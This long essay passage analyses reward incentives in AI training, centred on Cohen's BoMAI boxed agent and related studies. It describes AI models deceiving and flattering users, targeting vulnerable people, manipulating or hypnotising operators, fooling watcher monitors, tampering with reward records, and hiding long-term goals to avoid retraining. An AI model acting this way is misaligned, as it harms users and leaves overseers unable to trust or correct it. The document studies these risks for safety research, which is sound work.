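Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, argue that Dr. GRPO isn't neutral either, because counting every token equally gives long responses more weight. When right answers average 500 tokens and wrong ones 1,500, the push against wrong answers can have three times the weight of the push toward right ones. They propose averaging over the tokens of right and wrong responses separately, then weighting each average by the number of responses in that group.

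The two groups seem to mean different things by bias. Liu and colleagues derived their rule from the expected score, so its updates point, on average, in the direction that raises the score. Huang and colleagues object to how unevenly the two sides count within a group. Their results are good but not decisive. They compared three averaging rules on two models and two sets of questions, and theirs had the highest average accuracy at the end of training in three of the four comparisons, but the highest peak accuracy in only two.

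It is also unclear how much the division matters in GRPO itself. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, think its effect there is small, because the pushes from right and wrong responses roughly balance. They find a larger effect in a related method called GSPO, which leaves out responses whose probability has changed too much since the last update. In practice it leaves out more of the wrong responses, so the right ones have more influence, and for those the division favours shorter responses. With everything else held the same, one model's responses got longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

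Response length also depends on the training questions. Under GSPO, the same model's responses became much shorter when it trained on one set of questions, but grew longer when the experimenters added harder mathematics problems. Liu, Yin and colleagues expect responses to drift shorter when a model is mostly right and longer when it is mostly wrong.

Responses can shrink for other reasons. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median response got shorter during training for both models tested. Some early responses had rambled until they ran out of tokens without giving an answer, so the models may have learned to finish in time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses on one task shrank almost to nothing with plain GRPO and grew uncontrollably with a rubric-based reward and no length penalty. Adding a length penalty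 to the rubric-based reward kept their length stable.

A length penalty has to cover wrong answers too. In *Residual Advantage* (2026), the reward penalised length only when the answer was correct. Correct responses stayed below about 4,000 tokens on average, while incorrect ones grew to between 9,000 and 12,000, close to the maximum. This was a single training run, but nothing in the reward discouraged long incorrect answers.

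*Think Twice* (2026) found that penalising correct answers for their length can also go wrong. A correct response earned 1 if it was no longer than the median correct response in its group, and 0.5 if it was longer. A wrong response earned 0. The training method compares each score with the group's average, so it can discourage long correct answers even though they always score higher than wrong ones. Suppose 12 of 16 responses are correct, and six of those 12 are short and six are long. The average is (6 × 1 + 6 × 0.5) ÷ 16 = 0.56, which is above 0.5, so training makes the six long correct answers less likely. When half the correct answers are short, this happens whenever more than two thirds of the group is correct.

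The model was therefore learning to avoid valid reasoning on questions it found easy, and its performance declined. The fix was to keep the bonus for short correct answers but stop training the model away from long correct ones. An operator who lowers the reward for a late diagnosis, to make BoMAI answer promptly, could cause the same problem in a system trained this way. A slow but correct diagnosis might score below the average for its group, and the system would learn to give it less often.

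## Influencing how the operator judges

In the emergency example, the doubtful operator rates a true diagnosis 0.5 and a false reassurance 0.8, no matter when the rating comes. A designer who makes the rating earlier or later changes when the agent benefits from influencing the operator, but the agent still has a reason to do it, because the rating still depends on what the operator thinks.

### The path through the operator's beliefs

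For one answer and one rating, the causal diagram is short:

agent's answer → operator's beliefs → rating

The agent's answer affects the operator's beliefs, which affect the rating. Because the rating is the agent's return, the agent may have an incentive to control those beliefs.

Under the full definition that Everitt and colleagues give, the agent does have an incentive to control the operator's beliefs. With the doubtful operator, the agent's best answer is the false one, which earns a rating of 0.8. If the agent gave that answer but the operator ended up with the beliefs they would have had after the true one, the rating would fall to 0.5. The incentive exists because changing only the beliefs changes the return.

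Giving a single reward on a fixed scale stops the agent from raising its reward by influencing the number of ratings. The agent can still raise its reward by influencing what the operator believes. Nobody can prevent this unless the rating comes from somebody the agent can't reach, because good work also earns its rating by influencing the operator's beliefs. A sound proof earns a high rating only by convincing the operator that it is sound. If answers had no effect on what the operator believed, every answer would get the same rating.

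For the same reason, the test can't distinguish teaching from manipulation. An operator who trusts the true diagnosis rates it 1 and would have rated the lie 0.7, so the agent also has a control incentive when it tells the truth. *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2021) defines a stricter manipulation incentive, which also requires that the agent can affect how things turn out for the other party. But an honest doctor meets that condition with every prescription. To separate the two cases, we need another quantity, such as the rating the operator would give after checking the answer properly. Judgement manipulation raises the rating the agent gets without raising that one.

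The remedy that Everitt and colleagues propose for a system that recommends posts doesn't carry over to requests for a proof. They would reward the system for the clicks a model predicts from the user's original opinions, and they suggest training that model on how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it alone. This suits a news feed, whose designers want to leave the user's opinions as they were, but somebody who asks for a proof wants to learn something from it.

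In many systems, people's ratings train a second model, which then rewards the agent. The agent can still gain by influencing the people who train that model, which the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) calls feedback tampering.

### The easiest route to a full rating

A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* predicted that a powerful agent would manipulate the operator whenever it expected a reward below 1. The commenter concluded that BoMAI would never solve a problem harder than "hacking" the operator, which covers anything from hypnosis to an irresistible argument for giving full marks.

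Let s be the rating the agent expects from its best honest attempt at the task, and h the rating it expects from its best attempt to win the operator over. It makes the honest attempt only if

s > h

If h is 0.9, the agent does a routine calculation honestly, because the operator can check it and s is 0.98. It doesn't honestly attempt a research proposal for which s is 0.6. But s doesn't depend only on how hard the problem is. It can be high for a very hard problem if the agent can solve it and the operator can easily check the solution, and low for an easy question if the operator has a prejudice about the answer. An agent can also mix the two methods by writing a decent proposal and overselling it.

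Cohen agreed with the commenter's conclusion, though he expected the operator to be pretty hard to hack compared with other tasks.

The discussion then presented this limit on BoMAI's usefulness as an argument for its safety. Wireheading means getting the reward signal without doing the task. On this view, it makes the agent safer, because an agent that can get the full reward of 1 by persuading the operator has no reason to try anything harder, such as escaping.

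The same argument implies a trade-off. Making the operator harder to win over leads to more useful answers, but it also makes it more likely that the agent's easiest route to reward will be something else, such as interfering with the electronics. Suppose tampering would earn the agent an average reward of 0.7. While h is 0.9, the agent talks. If better training for operators lowers h to 0.5, an agent facing the research proposal gets 0.6 from honest work and 0.7 from tampering, so it tampers. The commenter thought the most dangerous arrangement was an operator who is hard to hack and really doesn't want to give full reward.

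Cohen rejected this account. He thought BoMAI was safe because a secure room leaves it with no goals in the outside world. The commenter had also admitted an exception for an agent that prefers 99.99% certainty to 99.98%. This exception is serious because an agent that maximises its expected return has that preference. If flattery brings an expected return of 0.98 and something drastic brings 0.99, BoMAI chooses the drastic option wherever the room allows it. An operator who is easily influenced makes drastic plans less attractive, but the room still has to be secure.

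### Models that learn whom to win over

BoMAI is a thought experiment, but people can train a language model on approval and see what it learns. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) does this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. The model talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made well-rated behaviour more likely and badly rated behaviour less likely, and the cycle repeated with the updated model. The experimenters used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

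| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | To encourage the desire |
| Help with a booking | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To lie about success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | Trying the action and enjoying it at first | To leave out the dangers |
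| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the model started out almost entirely well behaved. The therapy setting is the most informative here because each conversation consisted of one reply and one rating. The model received a single reward at the end, with no later ratings to collect and no reason to keep the user there, yet it still learned to tell people what they wanted to hear.

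Williams and colleagues then made the users more realistic. Most now gave good feedback, and only a minority approved of harmful encouragement. Each vulnerable user's background implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful desires while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the descriptions didn't reveal their gullibility, as long as something distinguished them from other users.

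The targeting matters for an agent with an operator. A company that pays people to rate answers usually gives the model no information about them, so the model can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But BoMAI's operator types a reply at every step, so by the end of a long session the agent has plenty of evidence about what this person finds convincing.

The study's main weakness is that it involved no real users. Williams and colleagues concede that their advice setting is unrealistic but argue that a few susceptible people among real users would be enough for harmful behaviour to emerge. They also repeated the training on Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters and saw the same increase in harmful behaviour. As evidence from real people, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback taught models to convince people that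 wrong answers were right.

In 2025, OpenAI accidentally ran a version of the experiment with real users. On 25 April, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

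According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which weakened the main reward signal that had been "holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI admitted in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This is the company's diagnosis of its own product, not a controlled experiment, but it fits what Williams and colleagues had found six months earlier.

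The decision to release the update shows a second way approval can mislead. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers said the model seemed slightly off, but the company went ahead because users rated it well in comparisons. The company used users' opinions, which flattery could influence, both to train the model and to check whether the training had gone well.

Later research looks for other causes of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) attributes it partly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training chat models on people's preferences. It also cites a test for sycophancy in theorem proving, where the user's opinion might be expected to matter least. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a paper in *Nature* which found that training models to be warm can make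 them less accurate and more sycophantic. It also cites a paper which found that the context of earlier interaction often increases sycophancy. If that holds for operators, an agent would flatter more near the end of a long session than at the start.

### How many turns come before the rating

The timing of ratings determines how long the agent can influence the operator before being rated. Suppose each answer can raise the operator's opinion of the agent by 0.01 more than the work deserves, and that these increases add up over 20 steps. If the operator rates every step, the first rating is too high by 0.01 and the last by 0.20, for an average of 0.105. If the operator rates only once, at the end, that rating is too high by the full 0.20, because all 20 answers have already influenced the operator's opinion.

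This also partly restores the agent's incentive to keep the operator present, since the agent can expect a better rating later if it has ten more turns to persuade them.

Cohen asked Wei Dai how likely it was that hypnosis, or something like it, would be the agent's best way to get reward. Dai put the probability above 90% if the agent's answers were numerous and long enough, and suggested limiting their number and length to make the system safer.

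In 2019 nobody could test this. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues have since measured how persuasive current models are, across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The typical chat lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The researchers compared each change in rating with the effect of a neutral chat about something else.

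| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | The AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The rows don't add up to one total because the AI's own effect varied a little between experiments. The researchers gave the debaters every advantage they could think of. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, and the researchers paid them to prepare and promised the best of them £1,000. For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations.

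The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to about 50 words per message, sent after about 90 seconds, which matched the debaters' length and pace. Without the limit, it had averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly. This supports half of Dai's suggestion, since shorter, slower messages reduced the AI's influence even though both versions kept people talking for about the same number of turns (6.4 and 6.5). But the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and most designers would not want an agent that persuasive arguing for its own reward.

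The number of checkable claims explains the difference. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation, against 12 for the restricted one, and the number of claims predicted how far people changed their minds. Whether the claims were true mattered little. People could barely tell when a persuader was making things up, and false claims were as strongly associated with feeling that they had learned a lot as true ones were. An operator who rates answers by how much they seem to have learned would therefore reward an agent for making more claims, whether or not those claims were true.

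The experiment differs from BoMAI's room in two ways, which have opposite implications for how easily the operator could be influenced. The researchers told the AI to persuade people about politics, so it wasn't trying to raise a rating of its own work, and it hadn't been trained on those people. The participants also had no particular reason to be on their guard. A trained operator who expects manipulation might resist it better, though nobody has tested one.

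### Putting a second person in the room

Cohen's main answer to the worry about hacking was that it wouldn't threaten humanity. If the operator comes out hypnotised, the designers can change the set-up and try again. He also proposed dividing the room in half, with one operator talking to BoMAI and a second watching the first for signs of hypnosis. The second could end the episode or, in another version, set all of its rewards to 0. The first operator couldn't easily communicate with the second, and any attempt to do so would be grounds for ending the episode at once.

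Suppose a method of influence earns a reward of h when it works, but the watcher notices it with probability c and enters a 0 instead. The method's expected reward is then (1 − c) × h. Here are some invented figures for an agent with several methods to choose from.

| Method | Rating if the watcher misses it | Chance the watcher notices | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypnosis | 1.0 | 90% | 0.10 |
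| Heavy flattery | 0.9 | 50% | 0.45 |
| A persuasive new outlook on life | 0.8 | 5% | 0.76 |
| Honest work | 0.6 | 0% | 0.60 |

Because of the watcher, the agent offers the operator a new outlook on life instead of choosing hypnosis. This is close to what Dai feared, since he worried less about hypnosis than about a world view which implied that the operator should be generous to the AI.

A better watcher could still make honest work worth more than persuasion. If the watcher noticed the new outlook 30% of the time, persuasion would be worth only 0.56. But people who look harder for manipulation also see it where there is none, because an operator who has just read a brilliant proof may look much like one who has been talked into something. If the watcher wrongly enters a 0 for one honest session in five, honest work is worth 0.48, and the agent goes back to persuasion.

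The timing of the reward affects how much the watcher can do. Suppose the watcher can only end the episode, and the agent earns 0.7 per step for ordinary answers. The agent wins the operator over at step 5 and gets 1 for every step from then on, until the watcher stops the session after step 15. If the operator gives a reward at every step, the agent has already collected 13.8, only slightly less than the 14 it would have earned from twenty honest steps. If the operator was going to enter a single reward at the end, and an interrupted session gets a default reward of 0, the agent loses everything. A single reward at the end gives the influence more time to build up, but the agent also loses far more if the watcher interrupts it.

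Williams and colleagues used a separate language model, similar to a watcher, to read the training conversations and remove those in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. This often helped, but it backfired in the booking setting. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to nudge users away from booking, for instance by questioning whether they should travel in such weather, which was harder for the separate model to detect. A variant that used the removed conversations as examples of bad behaviour, which is closer to Cohen's zero, was not clearly better.

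They also mixed ordinary safety training into the process, but it had little effect on the manipulation, even when it made up to 75% of the data. It did improve the models' scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a designer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the fix had worked. Those tests had often missed the manipulation even before the safety training was added.

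Dai and Cohen also discussed using a second AI as the watcher, in a debate where the operator is the judge. A losing debater can claim that its opponent is hacking the judge's mind and that the judge must stop reading. The judge can't safely check this by reading on. Cohen suggested that the judge should stop, but give the debater who made the claim only a 25% chance of winning, so that debaters wouldn't make it lightly. Dai pointed out that a debater who really does attack the judge's mind would then win 75% of the time even when its opponent exposes the attack.

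Cohen replied that the honest debater could expose the trick by argument instead of asking the judge to stop reading. This works only if countering manipulation is easier than carrying it out. Dai could find no argument for that assumption in the paper that proposed AI debate, and Cohen had little to add.

### Ideas that leave with the operator

Cohen's claim that people would survive a hacked operator depends on the damage being confined to the room. The agent has no interest in what happens after the door opens, but the operator leaves still believing whatever the agent made them believe. Dai worried that an operator might want to spread harmful but extremely persuasive ideas that could permanently limit what humanity achieves.

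*How BoMAI Might fail*, a later forum post, gives the example of an agent that finds a very convincing argument that humans should do whatever AIs want. The argument is an excellent way to get a high rating, but it could also spread widely once the operator goes home. The agent never planned for this. It chose the argument because it persuaded the operator, and an argument that persuades one person may well persuade others.

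Cohen accepted that this could happen but thought it unlikely. His rule of thumb was that surprising things rarely happen unless something is optimising for them. The agent optimises for one operator's rating, and a belief that brings down civilisation would be a surprising by-product of that. He still thought the question deserved an answer, because an agent like BoMAI would produce unprecedented states of mind. He compared it to the first nuclear reactions, when people were right to ask whether the unprecedented heat might ignite the atmosphere.

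The persuasion experiments offer him some support. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment, the AI had persuaded people to give far more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers had, but about four and a half months later the researchers detected no effect on a new donation. Most people seem to return to their earlier views. But these figures are averages after a single short chat, and an idea can spread if only a few people keep it and pass it on. The effect also fades too late to correct the rating that BoMAI's operator enters.

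Dai also objected to the plan of adjusting the design and trying again. He imagined that the agent has many ways to hack a mind, a few of which would be catastrophic. People who abandon the design after the first hacked operator run that risk once, but people who block the method and restart run it again each time. If one method in twenty is catastrophic and each restart brings a new method, the chance of meeting a catastrophic one is 5% on the first try and about 40% over ten tries. If only one method in a thousand is catastrophic, the chance over ten tries is about 1%.

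Cohen told Dai the argument didn't seem right to him, repeating that nothing pushes the agent toward the catastrophic methods. So they disagreed mainly about how common such methods are, and neither had a way to find out.

Repeated adjustment has another drawback, even without a catastrophe. People change the design when they notice that an operator has become strange, but not when the operator is pleased, apparently well informed, and slightly wrong. Each round removes a kind of influence that somebody recognised, so the process can end with either an honest agent or one whose influence nobody recognises, and the operators are satisfied in both cases.

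## What the end of an episode does to plans for the outside world

If BoMAI's operator carries a harmful idea out of the room, the harm is an accident, because the agent only wanted a good rating. The designers worried more about an agent that sets out to change the outside world. An agent that counts its reward indefinitely has a reason to do this, because with enough power over people it could take control of its own reward. Cohen and colleagues connect this to the Instrumental Convergence Thesis, roughly that an agent with a goal is likely to seek power because power makes almost any goal easier to achieve, and they present BoMAI as an exception.

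### Why outside power comes too late

Their argument has three steps:

1. BoMAI picks its actions only for the reward they bring in the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and the episode ends before that happens.
3. By then, the computer has recorded every reward for the episode.

Suppose the agent could persuade the operator to go home and write a program that would seize the lab within a week and enter a reward of 1 at every step from then on. An agent that counted next week's rewards might prefer this plan to any other. BoMAI would get no extra reward for it today, so it has no reason to devote a single step to it. In the causal diagram, today's answers can affect next week's rewards through the outside world, but they can't affect today's rewards that way. BoMAI therefore has no control incentive on the outside world, though it still has one on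 everything in the room that affects its reward, including the operator.

An agent that doesn't care about the outside world won't protect it. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the damage afterwards. Cohen and colleagues take this more seriously than ordinary deception but doubt that it is extremely dangerous. The agent can act outside only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving. They also think that a global catastrophe is probably not the most credible threat the agent could make. The first argument is weaker than it looks, because the operator has to do something after leaving, and Cohen and colleagues accept that the operator might act for the agent unknowingly.

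### A reward that could change later

The third step has a gap, because somebody could change the stored rewards later. The designers imagine an agent wondering whether it could trick the operator into starting a process outside that eventually alters a memory cell. This plan is worthless to the agent if "reward" means the number the operator types. But if it means whatever number the memory eventually holds, the plan might turn today's 0.7 into a 1, which gives the agent a reason to influence the outside world.

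A typed-reward model and a stored-reward model predict equally well until somebody tampers with the memory. BoMAI gives every model of the world a starting weight, called a prior, and then adjusts that weight according to how well the model predicts, so the ratio between the two models' weights doesn't change before any tampering.

Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI's predictions become accurate, but only for what happens when the agent or its human mentor acts as they normally would. The proof doesn't cover plans to alter the memory that haven't been tried, so the designers have to choose a prior that favours the typed-reward model.

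### Making the outside world expensive to model

Each of BoMAI's models is a program for a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The program reads the agent's actions and writes predictions of the operator's replies and rewards. It has two tapes for its working, a short one with ℓ cells and an endless one, and it alternates between two phases:

- During an episode, it can read actions and write predictions, but it can use only the short tape for its working.
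- Between episodes, it can use the endless tape, but it can't write predictions.

An accurate model can work within these limits. The room has finitely many possible states, so a finite tape can track it. The program can wait until the episode ends to compute what the operator did at home and how that will affect the next session.

A stored-reward model can't wait. If today's reward depends on what happens after the door opens, the program has to work out those later events before it writes today's reward, using only the short tape. It should therefore need a longer one. The designers make each model's starting weight proportional to

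β^ℓ

where β (beta) is a number between 0 and 1, so every extra cell lowers the weight.

Suppose the typed-reward model needs 1,000 cells and the stored-reward model needs 1,010, with the extra ten holding a crude account of the operator's trip home. With β = 0.5, the memory penalty alone reduces the stored-reward model's weight to about a thousandth of the typed-reward model's. With β = 0.1, it reduces it to one ten-billionth. BoMAI plans with only the most probable model, so if the weights depended only on memory, even a small difference would be enough to make it use the typed-reward model. But the starting weight also depends on the program, and the stored-reward program might start with a higher weight. A smaller β makes it more likely that the memory penalty outweighs any such advantage.

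The penalty also slows learning, because it applies to accurate models too, and the agent plans with a poor model of the operator until an accurate one overcomes the penalty. Suppose a crude model of the operator needs 100 cells, while an accurate one needs 1,000 and gives each episode's events twice the probability that the crude one does. With β = 0.5, the accurate model needs 900 episodes to make up for its 900 extra cells. With β = 0.1, it needs about 2,990.

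The 2021 version by Cohen and colleagues specifies the prior completely. A Turing machine can also store information in its internal states, and doubling their number is equivalent to adding one memory cell. The new version therefore charges for both kinds of storage:

Space = ℓ + log₂S

weight ∝ β^Space ÷ (S² × N_S)

Here S is the number of internal states and N_S is the number of machines with that many states. Cohen and colleagues prove that this prior has finite entropy, which roughly means the agent starts with only a finite amount to learn. Their proof that BoMAI eventually matches its human mentor requires finite entropy, which the first version assumed without proof.

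### The assumption and the theorem

The penalty helps only if the dangerous models need more memory. Cohen and colleagues call this the Space Requirements Assumption and define two terms to state it.

A model is benign if its predicted reward matches some real quantity that this episode's actions can't influence through the outside world. One such quantity is the number the operator types before leaving. The number in the memory next week doesn't qualify, because this episode's actions could still change it through the outside world. A model is ε-accurate from some episode on if, given how the agent behaves, its probabilities for all future events are within ε of the true ones.

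The assumption is that, for a small enough ε, every ε-accurate model that isn't benign uses more space than a perfectly accurate model of the world. From this they prove the Eventual Benignity Theorem:

lim(β→0) P[∃i₀ ∀i > i₀: ν̂ᵢ is benign] = 1

Here ν̂ᵢ is the model that BoMAI plans with in episode i. For any probability below 1 that the designers choose, there is a β small enough that, with at least that probability, BoMAI plans only with benign models from some episode onward.

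The proof combines three claims. With probability 1, BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes ε-accurate. By the assumption, an ε-accurate model that isn't benign uses more space than the truth. And as β shrinks, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI eventually stops choosing models that use more space than the truth. If all three hold, BoMAI eventually stops choosing non-benign models, because any it chose late enough would be ε-accurate and so use more space than the truth.

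The designers can't tell from the theorem how large i₀ is or whether the agent has reached it. For episodes before i₀, they rely on the informal argument that the agent will learn about the door long before it understands the outside world.

Cohen and colleagues admit that the evidence for the assumption is thin. They looked at a public leaderboard of agents trained in ten simulated environments and, for each environment, picked the above-median agent with the smallest neural network. They used the size of its widest layer as a proxy for memory. In environments described by two or three numbers, that layer had 20 and 8 units, while in the two described by 24 numbers it had 400 and 1,600.

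So larger environments tend to need larger networks. But the assumption is about adding the outside world to a model that already covers the room, and none of these environments contains another. Cohen and colleagues suggest testing pairs of environments in which one contains the other.

The assumption also has to cover stranger models, since the 2021 version notes that a model that isn't benign may not represent anything recognisable. A small model might predict the agent's usual sessions well but wrongly predict a large reward for some odd action the agent has never taken. BoMAI would discover the mistake by trying the action, but if the action affects the outside world, one try could cause harm.

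### What the room and the computer have to do

The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. Cohen and colleagues say that all results in computer science assume this, but the assumption matters more here than usual. Suppose the operator means to type 1.0 but types 0.1, and a technician corrects the record the next day. If the agent later reads the corrected number, the stored-reward model will have predicted it better than the typed-reward model. A single well-meant correction could therefore undo the advantage that the prior was meant to provide.

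This also depends on the room working as designed. The design assumes that information can leave only through vibrations, packets of matter, light or gravitational waves, and that the operator can't start a nuclear reaction using only their body and clothes. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the computer erases its memory and explosives destroy the whole apparatus, including the operator. Cohen and colleagues consider this occupational risk much smaller than a coal miner's.

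The solid support under the glass box is the hardest part to seal because vibrations can travel through it. One proposal is to cancel most of the vibration and mask the rest with random noise. This would limit how much information escapes during an episode, but some could still get out.

### Checking answers outside the room

A sealed room also keeps information out. The doubtful operator rated a true diagnosis 0.5 and a false reassurance 0.8, and a hospital could have corrected the operator within hours. If the designers let the operator visit the hospital before entering the rating, and the operator then gives a 1 for a correct diagnosis and a 0 for a wrong one, the true diagnosis earns more than the false reassurance.

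This change corrects the operator's judgement, but it also gives the agent a reason to influence the outside world, because its reward now depends on what happens at the hospital. The agent can get a 1 by being right or by making the test agree with its diagnosis. For example, it could tell a healthy operator that they are ill and recommend a remedy that produces an abnormal result.

| When the operator enters the rating | What the rating can take into account | What the agent can gain by influencing |
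|---|---|---|
| Before the door opens | Whatever the operator can work out in the room | The operator |
| After a hospital visit | A test result | The operator, the test and the staff |
| After a two-year drug trial | The results of the trial | The operator, the trial, and anyone who could change its results in two years |

Better checks usually take longer, which gives the agent more time to interfere with them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), which studies systems that can change what people want, gives two reasons why a longer horizon makes influence more likely. First, the system can learn longer plans. A system that never looks more than five steps ahead in training can't learn a plan that takes ten. Second, a plan that lowers reward at first has more time to make up the loss.

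Suppose a per-step agent that usually earns a reward of 0.7 per step could spend three steps winning the operator over, earning only 0.2 at each, and then earn 1 at every later step. It would lose 1.5 over those three steps and gain 0.3 at each step afterwards, so winning the operator over would increase its total reward only in an episode of more than eight steps.

A shorter horizon removes only some of these incentives. The paper cites cases where a system that looks one step ahead still gains from influencing people, and other work suggesting that a longer horizon can remove certain incentives. In the emergency example, an agent that cared about tomorrow's rewards would have a reason to tell the truth.

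Cohen and colleagues suggest a way to use outside checks without changing past ratings. If a convincing solution later turns out to be wrong, the operators learn more about the problem from its failure. A team of them goes back in, hears another proposal, and spends the following episode asking the agent to attack it. What people learn outside then improves later ratings, and no agent has a stake in what they find. But somebody has to act on a wrong answer, or at least test it, before anyone learns from it. That might be acceptable for a research proposal, but a wrong answer in medicine could kill a patient. The 2021 version also sketches a variant that scores the agent on how later events turn out while keeping it from believing that it can influence the record of those events.

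### Rewards that leak from one episode to the next

BoMAI ignores later episodes because its program adds up reward only until the current episode ends. A trained network usually contains no such instruction. Its designers divide the training into episodes, but whether the network learns to ignore later episodes depends on the training method.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with a game in which an agent cooperates or defects in each round. Its reward depends on that choice and on its choice in the round before.

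| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always brings 0.5 more reward in the current round and 1 less in the next. The experimenters set the discount factor γ to 0, so each round was in effect its own episode, and an agent that maximized reward only within its episode would always defect. Agents trained with a basic method almost always defected.

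The experimenters then added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each agent still learned only from its current reward, but agents in large populations with frequent replacement often learned to cooperate. An agent that usually cooperates probably cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to earn 0, while one that usually defects tends to earn −0.5. The cooperator is therefore copied, even though it would have earned more in that round by defecting.

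Q-learning, another common method, sometimes crossed the episode boundary without any selection between agents. It estimates the value of each action from past rewards. Because the agent usually repeats its last move, it mostly cooperates after cooperating and defects after defecting, so its estimates for the two actions can be about equal. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

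A company could cause the same kind of leak with a chatbot. Suppose it trains 20 copies, each only on the ratings within a session, and at the end of the month keeps the copy with the best recent ratings. A copy that gets its regular users to rate more generously over several weeks is more likely to be kept, although no single session rewarded it for planning ahead.

Krueger and colleagues tried to stop the leak by moving each agent to a different copy of the game after every round, so that its cooperation benefited whichever agent came next. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of basic training, though it still reached 20% with ten agents and selection after every round. The equivalent for the chatbot would be to give each copy new users every session.

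The remedy didn't work well in a more complicated simulation, where a system recommended news articles that changed what readers liked and which readers stayed. Population-based training made the system accurate sooner, but also made it change readers' interests more. This increase appeared only in systems with an accuracy above 60%. Less accurate systems changed readers' interests less than they did under basic training, so a designer who tested only a weak system could miss the problem.

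These were very small systems, and each agent in the cooperation game had a single adjustable number. The experiments show that a leak can happen without anyone changing the reward, but we can't infer from them how common such leaks are in large language models.

### Goals that outlast the episode

Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) separates two easily confused meanings of "episode". The "intuitive episode" is whatever unit the designers find natural, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The "incentivized episode" is the period over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, but it might be much longer than one conversation.

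Carlsmith thinks that under some training methods, the episode as designers define it matches the period over which training pushes the model to plan, though he describes his understanding of the details as hazy. He says these methods strengthen the actions that did well within an episode but give no credit for whatever led to a good episode. Designers still have to check that the two match. For example, Carlsmith says training pushes a language model to think beyond the token it is predicting, because the model benefits from using some of its computation to help with later tokens. Someone who treated the prediction of each token as an episode might miss this.

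Even if nothing carries over between episodes, a trained model can end up with goals that extend beyond them. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model might learn to want coins within those ten minutes or over all time. Both goals could earn the same reward in training, so the reward alone wouldn't correct the second.

BoMAI's design breaks a similar tie, between the typed-reward and stored-reward models, by penalising memory. In a trained network, the outcome depends on what the training process happens to favour. Carlsmith notes that training could favour simplicity, and that "maximise gold coins over all time" may be simpler than the same goal with a time limit.

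Designers might also give a model a long-term goal on purpose. A company that wants long-term profit could reward the model immediately for actions that seem likely to increase it. If the supervisors judge well, the model may earn the most reward by pursuing long-term profit.

Similarly, an operator in a sealed room might rate a drug proposal by how well they expect the drug to work in two years. BoMAI would try to raise that expectation. A trained network might instead learn to pursue the drug's actual success. Its goal would then depend on what happens after the door opens, even though every rating was given before that.

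A test can expose a model that only wants reward in the current episode. Testers put it in an episode where misbehaving earns reward, make sure it knows this, and see what it does. But a model with longer-term goals might give up the reward and behave well, because revealing those goals could lead people to retrain it.

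## Reward promised in exchange for work

The operators described so far have judged work after seeing it. An operator can also promise beforehand to press the reward button if the agent finishes a task. An agent that understands English can act on the promise and attempt something nobody has ever rewarded it for. A dog can't understand such a promise, so dog trainers have to reward one small improvement after another.

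### Making an agent want the press

In *Reward button alignment* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes follows this plan from the first button press to its eventual failure, and he calls it terrible. He considers a future AI that learns roughly the way he thinks the brain does. It plans with a model of the world, and it has a value function, a learned estimate of how good each situation is. The value function keeps changing as the agent acts and receives reward.

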